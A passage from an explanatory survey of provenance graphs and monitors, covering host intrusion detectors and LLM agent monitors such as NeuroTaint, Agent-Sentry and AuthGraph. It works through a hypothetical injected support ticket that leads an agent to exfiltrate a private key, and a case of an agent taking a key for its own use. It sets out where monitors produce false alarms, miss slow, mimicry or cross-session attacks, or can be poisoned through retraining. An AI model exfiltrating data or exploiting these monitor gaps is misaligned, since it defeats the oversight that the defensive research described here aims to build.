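The rules assume that malicious data that takes over a benign program does so soon after the program reads it. They also assume that an attacker would struggle to pass through several benign programs in a row, since each would need its own exploit. On data from two US government-sponsored attack exercises, weakening the tags cut false alarms by more than a factor of ten and made the graphs 35 times smaller, and Hossain and colleagues report that MORSE missed no significant attacker activity. Letting suspicion fade over time is riskier when an attacker can wait before acting.

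MORSE uses the same rates for every benign process, however unusual its behaviour. *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (Wang, Shen et al., 2025) argues that this is too crude. Firefox starting a Python script is much rarer than most of what Firefox does, so suspicion should fade more slowly in that case. The paper's system, CAPTAIN, learns separate settings for different nodes and events from a period of normal activity, and it cut false alarms by over 90% compared with earlier rule-based systems. The training assumes that nobody attacked the machine during that period.

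Other systems prune the graph by dropping links that seem unimportant. PrioTracker and NoDoze prioritize events or paths that are rare in past data, assuming that attackers do unusual things. One of the exercises shows how pruning can fail. The attack team disguised ransomware as ccleaner, a legitimate program that reads and deletes many files, and an ordinary backup copied the user's files soon after. A forward trace from the malware reached tens of thousands of nodes. SLEUTH, an earlier system that drops paths by assigning a weight to each link, still left more than 3,000. Hossain and colleagues argue that rarity would not separate the attack from the backup well either, because the real ccleaner behaves much like the fake one and the backup also reads many new files.

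Splitting a process into units can show that a link is false if the units are right, whereas pruning and fading tags rely on the unproven assumption that the link doesn't matter.

### The context window as a long-running process

An agent seems to have the same problem in its context window. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's context as all its prior inputs, outputs and reasoning, and any of this text may influence the next call. In a session of 28 tool calls, the second call has one possible cause among the earlier calls, the third has two, and so on. The total is 28 × 27 / 2 = 378 possible pairs of cause and effect, and a session twice as long has 1,540.

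In a single short session, 378 possible dependencies isn't many. A person could read through the 28 calls, and another language model could do so in seconds, whereas nobody can read a graph with tens of thousands of nodes. The problem is harder to dismiss for agents that run for days, start sub-agents or save notes for later. The harness may shorten a long conversation, which removes some of the old text, but the summary may depend on everything it replaced.

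The agent's problem is also fundamentally harder than the Firefox case, where the false links exist because the log leaves something out. The trojan's bytes came over one connection, and a sufficiently detailed recorder could have shown which. Taint tracking does this by labelling data and following the labels through a program's individual instructions, although it typically makes the program two to ten times slower. But a language model takes in all the text in its context window when it produces the next call, so a perfect recorder would correctly find that the call depended on all of it. An investigator wants to know which parts made a difference, and more detailed recording of the same kind cannot show that.

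A cautious tracker that ignores this distinction soon becomes useless. Once the agent reads one untrusted web page, the tracker has to mark every later action as untrusted, a problem researchers call label creep.

### Turns and tasks as units

Agents appear to have an advantage over Firefox because their work is already divided into turns. A turn starts with a user's message and ends with the agent's reply, and a task may cover several turns. The harness normally logs where turns begin and end, so nobody has to search a program for its loops. If the session of 28 calls had four turns of seven calls each, allowing links only within a turn would reduce the 378 pairs to 84.

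But a new turn doesn't clear the context window. A ticket that the agent read in the first turn is usually still there in the fourth, and the model reads it again before every call. Some of the 294 discarded pairs may therefore be real dependencies. BEEP can ignore most links between units because a server generally handles each request without referring to the previous one, but people often rely on an agent to remember earlier turns.

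Splitting works better when the harness gives each task a fresh context, as it may do for a sub-agent, because the boundary then limits what the model can see. The units can still influence each other through the instructions passed to the sub-agent, the answer it returns and any shared files or memory. These are the equivalent of BEEP's handovers, and a graph that omits them will have broken chains. If a single task takes all 28 calls, splitting by task rules out no possible causes.

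Another option is to track which documents the agent still uses, much as MORSE reduces suspicion over time. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) does this to shorten long conversations. Its system treats a document as out of use when no sentence in the last two turns appears to draw on it. In tests on ten constructed sessions that changed topic halfway through, the system never set aside a document still in use, but it detected the abandoned one only 30% of the time. When it missed one, it had usually failed to connect the document to the agent's answers in the first place.

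### Tracing content through rewording

If dividing the session does not work, a monitor can look for traces of each source in what the agent produces. Exact matching misses text that the model has paraphrased, summarised or translated, so LMLineage, from Lenovo's security laboratory, compares meanings. For each sentence in an answer, it finds the best-matching stretch of words in each input document. It then converts the sentence and these stretches into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and picks the document whose stretch is most similar. It uses the similarity as a confidence score for that source and attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge. In one real session, it attributed a sentence 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model.

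Hou and colleagues tested it on three models' answers to ten questions in Chinese. It named the right type of source (the user's prompt, a web page or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of the sentences. When the researchers combined the questions into longer sessions, accuracy was 55% to 63%.

Comparing each answer sentence with every sentence in every document took at least 17 times as long and did worse, at 41% to 57%. A web page with thousands of sentences is far more likely to contain a similar sentence by chance than a user's prompt with two or three. Any similarity-based monitor could have this problem, because accidental matches increase as the agent reads more.

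The test set was small, and a language model helped produce the reference answers. Hou and colleagues also leave security uses out of scope. Their results give little evidence of whether the method would work on text written to deceive it or on a short shell command.

### NeuroTaint

Cai and colleagues designed their system, NeuroTaint, for security from the start. It needs a list of sources that might contain an outsider's text, such as web pages and emails, and a list of sensitive actions, such as sending an email or running code. For each sensitive action, NeuroTaint tries to determine whether and how an untrusted source influenced it.

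NeuroTaint builds a dynamic context provenance graph. Each node records a tool call, its arguments, its session and labels for the sources that may have affected the call. Each edge records the label it passes on, the method that found the link and a confidence score. When an agent saves something to long-term memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves the text, even days later. The graph supplies candidate links, which NeuroTaint tests only when the agent takes a sensitive action.

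It distinguishes three kinds of flow:

- **Explicit content propagation** means that text from the source appears in the action, possibly reworded. In one example, hidden text on a web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, and the agent puts the details in its own words.
- **Implicit control influence** means that the source changes what the agent does without its text appearing in the action. For example, a search result might describe a false company procedure and lead the agent to send its results to an outside server.
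- **Asynchronous provenance reuse** means that the influence passes through memory or between sessions. An agent might store a confidential sales forecast on Monday and put it in a report on Thursday.

NeuroTaint runs four checks for explicit content, from strictest to loosest. It first adds a random marker to each source's text and looks for that marker in the action. It then measures how much wording the source and action share, and compares their overall meaning. Finally, it compares the action with small sections of the source, in case a planted sentence is buried in a long page.

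If all four find nothing, NeuroTaint tests whether the source affected the decision. It replaces the source's text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint counts that as evidence of influence.

The test used 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues wrote for 20 agent frameworks. Half involved influence from an untrusted source and half did not. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, a system that restricts which sources may feed which tools and treats a path between the two as strong evidence of a flow. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, against 0.505 and 0.540 for FIDES. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and it came to 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for FIDES. The breakdown is more informative:

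| Kind of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content copied or reworded | 130 | 122 | 86 |
| Influence on a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No influence, but a similar topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No influence, and the model could know the content anyway | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| No influence, other cases | 180 | 1 | 94 |

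The fourth row is the most worrying because NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 cases in which the source and the action were about the same subject but unconnected. These cases were too few to affect the overall score much, but agents mostly read documents about the subject they are working on. If half of the harmless cases had been of this kind and NeuroTaint's error rate on each kind had stayed the same, its overall false positive rate would have been about 50% instead of 8%.

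NeuroTaint's lead over FIDES is also less impressive than it looks. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have had an F1 score of 0.667, well above that of FIDES, which flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks. NeuroTaint has a clear advantage only on the test its designers built to measure influence, which is what it detects. On two existing collections of agent attacks, where the labels concern unsafe actions instead, the two systems scored almost the same.

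NeuroTaint collects its record while the agent runs but analyzes it offline afterwards, so it can explain a leak but not prevent one. The analysis takes an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether each of the 203 flagged cases was unsafe. It rejected all 16 false alarms, but also 8 of the 187 correct flags.

### Ruling out links from the source code

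Source code analysis can rule out some links before an agent runs. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes AgentSecGraph, which examines an agent's source code instead of its recorded sessions. For example, a tool might accept text from the model but replace it with a fixed command before running anything. A session log would show text going in and a command running, which looks like a link, but the code shows that the text doesn't affect the command.

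AgentSecGraph looks for potentially dangerous operations, such as running a command or writing a file, and works backwards to see whether an input from the agent could reach them. It analyzed 67 public code repositories in 51 minutes on a laptop and found 23,866 such operations, with evidence of a dependency for 41%. The share was 84% for writing files but under 2% for controlling a browser. Cui warns against reading this gap as a difference in risk, since it may only reflect what the analysis can follow.

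A possible dependency is also not necessarily a security flaw. Cui reproduced 22 of the behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 did not qualify as vulnerabilities because of safeguards or limits on use.

The method follows data only locally within the code, is weaker for JavaScript and TypeScript than for Python, and can miss dependencies. It analyses the software around the model, so it can show that the model's output reaches a shell but not which document led the model to write the command. A monitor can best use it to remove some impossible links from the graph before the harder tracing begins.

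### Why influence on a decision is harder to trace

A monitor can compare copied content with its source. If a private key appears in a web request, the monitor can match it to the original, and even a reworded sentence keeps some of its meaning. But if an agent opens the key file because of something it read in a ticket, the resulting command may contain only the file's path and nothing that resembles the ticket.

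Ordinary programs have a version of this problem. A program might read a password and print "yes" if it is longer than ten characters and "no" otherwise. The output reveals something about the password without containing any of it. Ma and colleagues list such implicit flows among the weaknesses of taint tracking. A tracker that ignores them misses real leaks, but following them all makes it label far too much. An analyst can inspect the line of code where a program makes its choice, but a model's choice has no such line.

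NeuroTaint addresses this problem by using another model to guess what would have happened without the source. The confidence score is that model's own estimate, and Cai and colleagues say it should not be read as a calibrated probability. Rerunning the agent several times without the source gives better evidence, but it takes more compute and may not be safe or possible if the agent has already changed the systems it was working on.

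Removing one source at a time can mislead as well. Suppose two manuals tell an agent to restart a server. If either one were removed, the agent would still restart the server because of the other, so someone running the test could conclude that neither had any influence. The alternative is to remove sources in combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional source.

### The cost of too many links, and of too few

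A monitor that traces too much treats ordinary work as suspicious. FIDES flagged 106 of the 200 harmless scenarios in Cai and colleagues' test, largely because a source and a sensitive action appeared on the same path. If the monitor blocks actions, the agent can no longer read a web page and then write a report. If it only warns people, they have to check a long list of irrelevant links, and the document that matters may be one of dozens.

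Tracing too little makes the graph cleaner but can hide the cause, as happened when TASER's cuts removed the malicious email and when BEEP's training missed the "back" button. With an agent, a missing link can also lead investigators to blame the wrong thing. Without the edge from the ticket to the decision to open the key file, the trace ends at the agent and the user's innocent request. A hijacked agent would then look like one acting on its own aims, and investigators might retrain or replace the model while the planted text stayed in the ticket for the next agent to read.

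## Deciding which behaviour is suspicious

A path from a private key to an outside address may show a theft, or it may show an agent logging in to a server that its user asked it to update. The graph can look the same in both cases, so a monitor needs a standard to judge it by, and three are in use. The first is a set of written rules describing behaviour that security experts consider dangerous. The second is learned normal behaviour, a statistical model of what a machine or agent usually does, and the monitor flags departures from it. The third is the authorised task, and the monitor flags actions that the user's request doesn't call for.

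*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo et al., 2018) divides host detectors in a similar way. Misuse-based detectors match known attacks and miss new ones. Anomaly-based detectors learn normal behaviour and can raise many false alarms. Specification-based detectors enforce policies that experts write for each application, which takes a lot of time. Checking an agent's actions against its authorised task is closest to specification-based detection, except that the user writes a new specification with every request, usually without thinking of it as one.

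### The support ticket under each standard

Suppose again that a user asks an agent to summarise a support ticket, and the agent also opens a private key file and sends a request to an unfamiliar address.

A written rule might forbid any process that has read a private key from contacting an address outside an approved list. It would flag the agent whether it had been hijacked, had made a mistake or was taking the key for its own use. It would also flag the agent when its user asks it to log in to a new server.

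A model of normal behaviour would compare the session with earlier ones. If the agent has only summarised tickets before, opening the key file stands out. If the agent also updates servers every afternoon, opening the key file and contacting outside machines are both routine. They are odd only when the request was for a summary, and a model trained without the requests can't detect that.

Under the third standard, the request is enough to judge most of the behaviour, because summarising a ticket requires neither a key nor an outside address. The honest mistake is still hard to judge, because we can't tell from the request whether the user would mind the agent visiting a public status page.

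### Rules and attack stages: SLEUTH and HOLMES

Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues (2018), in *SLEUTH*, start from an attacker's motive and means. There is a motive if an event would help an attacker run their own code, alter an important file or steal data. The attacker has the means if an untrusted source could have influenced the event. To track this, SLEUTH gives every process and file a trust tag (benign authentic, benign or unknown) and a confidentiality tag (secret, sensitive, private or public), and passes the tags along the edges of the graph. It raises an alarm in four situations:

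- A trusted process runs or loads a less trusted file.
- A process running less trusted code changes a more trusted file.
- A process running unknown code sends data to the network after taking in sensitive data.
- A process running unknown code makes a file or a region of memory executable.

Each process has two trust tags, one for its code and one for the data it has read. A browser that opens a strange web page has read untrusted data but still runs trusted code, so the last three rules don't apply to it. In one Linux recording, using separate tags reduced data-leak alarms from about 122,000 to 159.

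The same split is a problem for an AI agent. The harness is trusted code and the ticket lowers only the harness's data tag, so the leak rule would not fire when the agent sends out the key. But text can steer an agent much as code steers a program. SLEUTH's rules can allow for this, and one of them already treats all input to the bash shell as code. Extending that rule to agents would catch the ticket, but it would also bring back label creep, with an alarm for every later change to a trusted file.

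SLEUTH works only if the machine starts clean, the audit log is trustworthy, the attacker comes from outside, and unfamiliar code is rare. Hossain and colleagues expect software updates but don't expect staff to download unknown programs from random sites. On four Ubuntu servers, one exception for the package manager prevented any alarms from more than 10,000 updated files. A coding agent that fetches and runs public packages all day would probably need many such exceptions.

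HOLMES, from an overlapping team, looks for suspicious steps that together form an attack. Its rules assign events to seven stages: initial compromise, gaining a foothold, gaining privileges, exploring the machine, moving to other machines, completing the mission and cleaning up. A rule for a later stage usually applies only if the graph connects the event to an earlier stage. HOLMES measures the connection's strength by the smallest number of programs an attacker would have to compromise separately to control the whole path. If a hijacked web server writes to a log and an administrator later opens that log with another program, the number is two. In tests, HOLMES ignored connections that required more than three separate compromises.

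Each stage i gets a severity Sᵢ from the worst event in it: 2 for low, 6 for moderate, 8 for high, 10 for critical, and 1 if nothing matched. The score is the product of all seven Sᵢ^wᵢ, where the weight wᵢ = (10 + i)/10 rises slightly with each stage. Because the severities multiply, several moderate events in different stages can score higher than a single critical event.

The ticket would match four of the rules. The agent reads from an untrusted address (stage 1, low), sends data to one (stage 2, low), opens a sensitive file (stage 4, moderate) and then leaks data (stage 6, high):

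2^1.1 × 2^1.2 × 6^1.4 × 8^1.6 ≈ 1,690

The threshold in HOLMES's live test was 1,378, so this score would raise an alert. But a harmless visit to a status page would get the same score if the agent had opened the key file first. And if the company had listed its ticket service as a trusted address, the first step would not match, so the later rules that depend on it would not match either.

In recordings of nine staged attacks, HOLMES's lowest score for an attack was 608 and its highest score for harmless activity was 338. Milajerdi and colleagues then ran it live for two weeks without knowing what the attack team had planned. It missed no attacks that they know of, but it raised false alarms about system administrators who logged in from untrusted addresses, because the severity of their actions accumulated. Another two weeks of only harmless activity produced no false alarms. Agents could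 trigger the same false alarms as the administrators, because they also take instructions from elsewhere and then run a series of powerful commands.

### Learned normality: KAIROS

KAIROS learns from a period of harmless activity and uses no list of bad behaviour. It learns to predict which of nine types of event will occur each time two nodes interact. For each node (a process, file or socket), it stores a state, which is a list of numbers summarising the node's history. When a new event arrives, one neural network combines the states of the two nodes and their neighbours, and a second uses the result to give a probability for each event type. KAIROS then compares this prediction with the actual event and updates the states of both nodes.

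The reconstruction error measures how poorly KAIROS predicted an event's type. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability KAIROS gave to the actual type. The error is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. A large error means that the event doesn't fit the patterns in the training data, but the event may still be harmless.

Single errors are too common to be worth an alert, so KAIROS combines them in several steps:

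1. It divides time into windows of 15 minutes and picks out events whose error is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's average.
2. It marks a node as suspicious if the node took part in such an event and is also rare. Rarity is ln(N / (Nᵥ + 1)), where N is the number of windows in the harmless data and Nᵥ the number that contain the node. With 1,000 windows, a file that never appeared scores 6.9 and one that appeared in 499 scores 0.7.
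3. It puts windows that share a suspicious node into the same queue, even if they are far apart in time.
4. It scores each window by the average of its large errors and multiplies the scores of all windows in the queue. If the product exceeds a threshold set on separate harmless data, KAIROS raises an alert.

Three windows with scores of 2, 3 and 2.5 give a queue score of 15. After an alert, KAIROS groups closely connected events with large errors into small graphs for an analyst to read. For the Firefox attack described earlier, it reduced the whole log to a graph of 29 events.

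Cheng and colleagues assume that no attacker was present during training and that KAIROS's training data thoroughly covered the system's normal activity. The second condition is difficult to meet. In one of the DARPA recordings, every false alarm came from a screen-capture program that was missing from the training data. Retraining on the first day's false alarms removed the two falsely flagged windows on the second day, but someone first had to establish that the program was harmless. An attacker could also exploit retraining to make the model treat an attack as normal.

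KAIROS might not flag the ticket. It predicts the type of an event between two given nodes, and an agent often reads files, so KAIROS might predict the reading of the key correctly. The file would then be rare but not anomalous, and would fail the test in step 2. A later section covers how detectors of this kind perform when others retest them.

CAPTAIN, introduced earlier as a fix for dependency explosion, combines the first two standards. People write its rules, and it learns their settings, including separate alarm thresholds for different processes and events. For example, the program that handles remote logins routinely starts a shell, while Firefox almost never does. A single threshold for both would either give the analyst too many login alarms or miss a hijacked browser. Wang and colleagues also let trust vary continuously, which helps with cloud addresses that both ordinary companies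 and attackers use.

### Agent-Sentry

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) applies a learned model of normal behaviour to agents and uses the task to settle doubtful cases. The nodes of its graph are the user's prompt and each tool call, rather than processes and files. For each argument of a call, an edge runs to the call from the source of the value. If an agent pays a bill using an amount from the user and an account number from an email, the payment has one edge from the prompt and one from the call that read the email. Each argument also has a label for whether the agent copied the value, derived it or made it up. The agent reports these sources itself. This is a weakness, and the software only partly offsets it by searching the original texts for the values.

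Some tools retrieve text that outsiders can write, such as emails and web pages. Agent-Sentry calculates how many of these a value has passed through in a row:

depth = 0, if the source is the user or a trusted tool
depth = 1 + the greatest depth among that retrieval's own arguments, if the source is untrusted

If the user gives a ticket number and the agent takes a web address from the ticket, the address has a depth of 1. If the ticket links to a page and the agent takes the address from that page, the depth is 2. Sequeira and Iqbal treat a depth of 2 or more as the signature of a planted value that has passed through intermediaries, but an agent following links for legitimate research would produce the same depth.

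Agent-Sentry checks only calls to action tools, which send or change something. Opening the key file would pass, and the check would come when the agent tried to send its contents. There are three layers:

- **Structure.** A classifier looks at 17 features of the graph, such as the depth and the share of arguments that came from the user, and estimates the probability that the call is malicious. It allows the call below 0.33 and blocks it from 0.66 upwards. Another version uses 11 handwritten pattern detectors, whose useful combinations a search finds from recorded runs.
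- **Known values.** If the first layer is unsure, the second looks up values such as recipients and account numbers in a list from earlier harmless runs. A familiar value is enough only if it came from a trusted source. A colleague's email address may be the right recipient in one task and an attacker's chosen recipient in another, and the source can tell them apart where a plain list can't.
- **Intent.** A language model compares what is left with the user's request. It sees short extracts from the untrusted text, with a warning to treat them as data.

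The training data came from seven agents, including ones for banking, travel, shopping and GitHub, a site for sharing code. A language model invented 757 tasks and others were rewordings of these, which gave 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful attacks. Sequeira and Iqbal also tested on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two existing collections of agent tasks and attacks. The results depend heavily on what the system had seen before:

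| Test | Classifier: harmless runs allowed / attacks blocked | Handwritten detectors: harmless runs allowed / attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks, held-out runs | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
| Existing tasks, trained only on the new tasks | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
| Existing tasks, held-out runs | 69.1% / 91.2% | 87.1% / 93.2% |
| Existing tasks, same runs for fitting and testing | not tested | 95.1% / 94.3% |

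The paper's headline figures are in the last row, where the system had already seen the answers. The second row is a better guide to a new deployment. In that row, the classifier stopped more than a third of harmless runs.

The language model did nearly as well without the other two layers. With a carefully tuned prompt, it allowed 98.0% of harmless runs on the new tasks and blocked 95.4% of attacks. With an untuned prompt, these rates dropped to 82.0% and 75.5%. The graph makes the system faster and less reliant on a model that an attacker's text could mislead. The full system consulted the model for 3.1% of decisions and added an average of 0.07 seconds to a run, compared with 2.4 seconds for the model alone.

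All the attacks in these tests were prompt injections. A run counted as harmless if the agent completed the user's task and nobody had planted an injection. A run in which the agent produced a good summary but also took a key for its own use would therefore have gone into the training data as normal.

### Comparing what was done with what was authorised

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, which judges an agent's behaviour mainly against the user's task. For the authorisation graph, one of the two graphs AuthGraph builds, a planner model lists the expected tool calls and the permitted sources of each important argument. At this stage the planner sees only the user's request and the list of tools, so text planted in emails or web pages can't influence this first plan. AScope's intent check, by contrast, relies partly on the agent's own declared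 plan.

The second graph records what the agent did and why. The model that builds it reads the whole run, including any planted text, which may trick it into recording, for example, that a value came from the user. Wang and colleagues accept this and call the result the injected reasoning graph. They rely on the mismatch between this graph and the authorisation graph to reveal an attack, rather than trying to make the builder immune to deception.

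In one AuthGraph example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and a planted hotel listing supplies a false flight code. Booking a flight is authorised, so a check on the tool's name would pass. But the authorisation graph requires the flight code to come from the flight search. AuthGraph looks for the code in the original search results, doesn't find it and stops the booking.

The comparison has three steps. If the agent has finished the plan and calls an unauthorised tool, AuthGraph blocks the call automatically. If the agent makes an unexpected call before finishing the plan, a model judges whether it is a reasonable extra step, such as checking a calendar before booking. Finally, AuthGraph checks where the arguments came from, by matching text where possible and using a model otherwise. In the ticket example, the plan would probably include little beyond fetching the ticket,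 so the first step would stop the agent from opening the key file. The method doesn't depend on there being an outside attacker, so it is promising for agents acting on their own aims, but the tests contained only injections.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, AuthGraph cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 40% to 1%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended, the attack success rate fell from 39% to 2% and task completion from 53% to 51%. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, task completion on AgentDyn fell more, from 50% to 37%.

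AuthGraph's checker takes only the sequence of tool calls from the second graph. It ignores the edges that record the agent's reasoning, because the builder may have got them wrong. The second graph therefore matters less than the name suggests, since in practice AuthGraph compares a plan with a list of calls and searches the original text. AuthGraph also relies on a model's judgement more than this design implies. Removing the check on unexpected tools, which uses a model, raised the attack success rate to 21%, more than removing either of the other steps did.

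Some requests can't be fully planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to answer urgent emails, the planner has to read the emails before it can choose the steps. AuthGraph then shows the planner the text, so the planner is no longer isolated, and restricts the additional steps to a list of tools chosen beforehand. Wang and colleagues exclude cases where the user tells the agent to do whatever an email says and cases where the authorised source itself contains false data.

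### Nodes, edges and paths in groups of agents

When several agents share a task, each may stay within its role while the group does something nobody asked for. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models such a group as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools and whose edges are messages and tool calls. One version of the graph, prepared in advance, contains every permitted interaction, and another records what happens during a run.

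SentinelAgent checks nodes, edges and paths for suspicious behaviour. At each node, it checks whether the agent or tool behaves as its role requires, for example that an agent doesn't invent details of a tool call. At each edge, it looks for planted instructions or a message that changes the task without permission. Language models perform most of these node and edge checks. SentinelAgent also compares the sequence of steps along a path with a library of known attack paths. If the path matches but its nodes and edges seem normal, it refers the case to a person.

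For SentinelAgent's path check, a model infers dangerous paths, which security experts then correct and extend. This makes the system closer to written rules than to a model of normal behaviour. The check was originally going to be stricter. SentinelAgent can predict the normal paths from the agents' job descriptions, and the simplest policy would be to flag all other paths, but He et al. say this would cause too many false positives.

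One of the two SentinelAgent case studies shows why paths aren't enough to identify attacks. In an email assistant, one agent classifies each message and may pass it directly to another that writes and sends a reply. Simple messages normally take this route, but so does an attack in which a malicious email leads the assistant to send false information. The two differ only in the content of the messages and the recipient. The other study used Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose group of agents. SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both, but He and colleagues give no detection or false positive rates, so the studies at most demonstrate the design.

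### Does a written task make agents easier to judge?

Unlike a web server, an agent receives a natural-language request describing its current task. This seems like a large advantage, and AuthGraph's results on AgentDojo are decent evidence that the advantage is real. Given only the request and the tools, a planner could usually identify which calls belonged to the task.

However, many requests leave out information the monitor needs. "Pay the bill" doesn't identify the bill if there are several, and Sequeira and Iqbal leave such requests out of scope. Even when a request is clear, the important choice may depend on a document. Many tasks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn tell the agent to read a file and pay whatever it lists, so the account number legitimately comes from text that an outsider could have written. Sequeira and Iqbal blame these prompts for part of the drop in harmless runs allowed,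 from 96.4% to 64.4%, but new sequences of tools also contributed.

A task can also have many acceptable routes. CaMeL, an earlier defence that fixes a plan from the user's request, stopped every AgentDyn attack in Wang and colleagues' tests but completed none of the tasks. Progent, which checks each call against a policy, completed 7% of them with GPT-4o. In Sequeira and Iqbal's tests, Progent allowed 93.7% of harmless runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn together. Sequeira and Iqbal replayed recorded runs, while Wang and colleagues counted finished tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But Progent's results clearly depend a lot on who writes the policy and how closely it fits the test.

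The third difficulty is that a model has to interpret both the request and the action. Agent-Sentry's judge gave much worse answers after a change to its instructions alone. If the agent and its judge misinterpret an ambiguous request in the same way, comparing the action with the request will not reveal the mistake.

I think the advantage therefore lies mainly in the easy cases. The wording of a task makes it easier to spot unrelated actions, such as opening a private key to summarise a ticket. It helps much less with choosing between two bank accounts or deciding whether the user would have accepted a detour.

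### Do agents have a normal to learn?

The opposite worry is that agents vary too much for any model of normal behaviour to work. Slightly rewording a request can change which searches an agent runs and the order of its calls, and a new model or tool can suddenly change how the agent usually behaves.

For agents with a single business purpose, this worry seems overstated. On held-out runs of the new tasks, Agent-Sentry's classifier allowed at least 97% of harmless runs for five of the seven agents, including those for banking and travel. Its features help because they describe where values came from and leave out the exact wording of a request. A payments agent may phrase things differently each time and still take the recipient from the user.

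But this definition of normal was narrow. When Sequeira and Iqbal applied the classifier to the existing tasks, it allowed 78% of harmless banking runs, 54% of harmless GitHub runs and 45% of harmless shopping runs. The samples were small (only 11 harmless shopping runs), but the order makes sense because GitHub and shopping agents routinely act on text from issues and product pages, so their ordinary work resembles an injection.

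General coding agents are likely to be harder still. They work on a different project each day, install unfamiliar packages, and write and run new programs. KAIROS's false alarms came from one new screen-capture program on one system, whereas a coding agent may create several new programs in an hour. Sequeira and Iqbal limit their claims to agents built for a specific use, and He and colleagues' study of Magentic-One didn't measure false positives, so neither provides evidence that a general agent behaves consistently enough for a detector to learn what is normal.

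Some of a coding agent's habits may be stable even if its commands vary. It might use the same few credentials, publish code to the same places and rarely touch files outside its project. A monitor could learn these habits and judge everything else against the task, although a request like "whatever it takes to get the tests passing" barely specifies which actions are allowed or forbidden.

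## Attacks spread over weeks or many sessions

Comparing an agent's actions with its current request covers only one task at a time. Suppose an agent reads a support ticket in March and saves a line from it as a note. In April, during unrelated work for the same user, the agent retrieves the note and, because of it, sends a file to an unfamiliar address. Saving the line and sending the file were each slightly odd, but a month and dozens of harmless sessions separate them.

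A slow attack is spread over weeks or many sessions. Its steps may each look odd, but a detector misses the attack because it never examines them together. In mimicry, the steps look normal, so a detector could examine all of them together and still not flag them. A detector needs a longer memory to catch slow attacks, whereas a better model of normal behaviour helps it catch mimicry. An intruder can combine mimicry with a slow attack.

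### Windows, fading evidence and keeping everything

An audit log keeps growing, so a detector needs a rule for which events to compare. One option is to split the log into windows, such as the 15-minute ones in KAIROS. Short windows limit how much data the detector holds at once and let it report results soon after the events. They also keep a handful of malicious events from being lost among millions of harmless ones.

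Time windows can separate related steps of an attack, even a quick one, since events at 10:14 and 10:16 may fall on either side of a boundary. KAIROS partly addresses this by linking windows into queues. Other detectors rely on a separate system to connect the steps. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how host detectors handle time, gives the example of CrossGuard, whose windows are shorter than the gaps between attack steps in its own industrial test. CrossGuard leaves the connecting to a SIEM, the central system where a company collects its security alerts, without specifying how the SIEM should do it.

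Other systems give evidence less weight as it ages instead of setting a sharp cutoff. An old step never drops out completely, but it eventually has too little weight to affect the result. MORSE uses this approach to reduce false links.

HOLMES keeps adding to a scenario as long as the graph connects the events. This suits detecting slow attacks, but it also explains HOLMES's false alarms about system administrators.

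With a written rule, the detector can be more selective about what it keeps. One of Heinzl and Nissl's examples matches a program that descends from a downloaded file and sends data out within 72 hours of the download. The detector has to carry the identity and time of the download along the chain of processes. If it restarted the 72 hours at every step, it would wrongly match a chain with steps at hours 70 and 140. A rule like this needs very little memory because the detector can ignore everything that doesn't descend from a download, but somebody has to think of the pattern in advance.

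### A score that fades with age

AScope's path scores use fading. The later version of its paper, *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gives the score of a path as:

score = sum of w(eᵢ) × γ^(tₘ − tᵢ) over all events in the path

Here w(eᵢ) is the event weight explained earlier, tᵢ is the event's time, and tₘ is the time of the last event in the path. The exponent is therefore the event's age at tₘ. The decay factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, and when it equals 1, older events keep their full weight.

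The paper gives neither a value for γ nor a unit of time, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose an event has a weight of 10 and γ is 0.9 per hour. If the path ends 48 hours later, the event contributes 10 × 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.06. The event is still in the system's graph, but it has almost no effect on which paths the supervisor model checks.

A larger γ would preserve more of the old event's weight, but harmless events would fade more slowly too. At 0.998 per hour, the same event would still contribute about 9.1 after 48 hours. Now consider a long-running path that does routine work with sensitive files and gains 0.1 of harmless weight every hour. Its score levels off at 0.1 / (1 − γ), which is 1 with the smaller γ and 50 with the larger one. With the smaller γ, the routine path ranks far below a new event of weight 10 but above the two-day-old event. With the larger γ, it ranks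 above both. A defender who raises γ therefore also has to find a way to remove the harmless weight, or have the supervisor check many more paths.

The AScope tests do not show where the balance lies, because each complete scenario had only about 2,000 log entries and none of the experiments measured detection over long periods.

### What timestamps can and cannot establish

Windows and decay both depend on timestamps, and Heinzl and Nissl argue that detectors rarely say what their timestamps mean. They distinguish several notions of time:

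- **Event time** is when the recorder says that something happened, according to the clock on that machine.
- **Observation time** is when the record reaches the system that analyses it.
- **Causal order** is the order implied by the flow of information. For example, a process must start before it can do anything.

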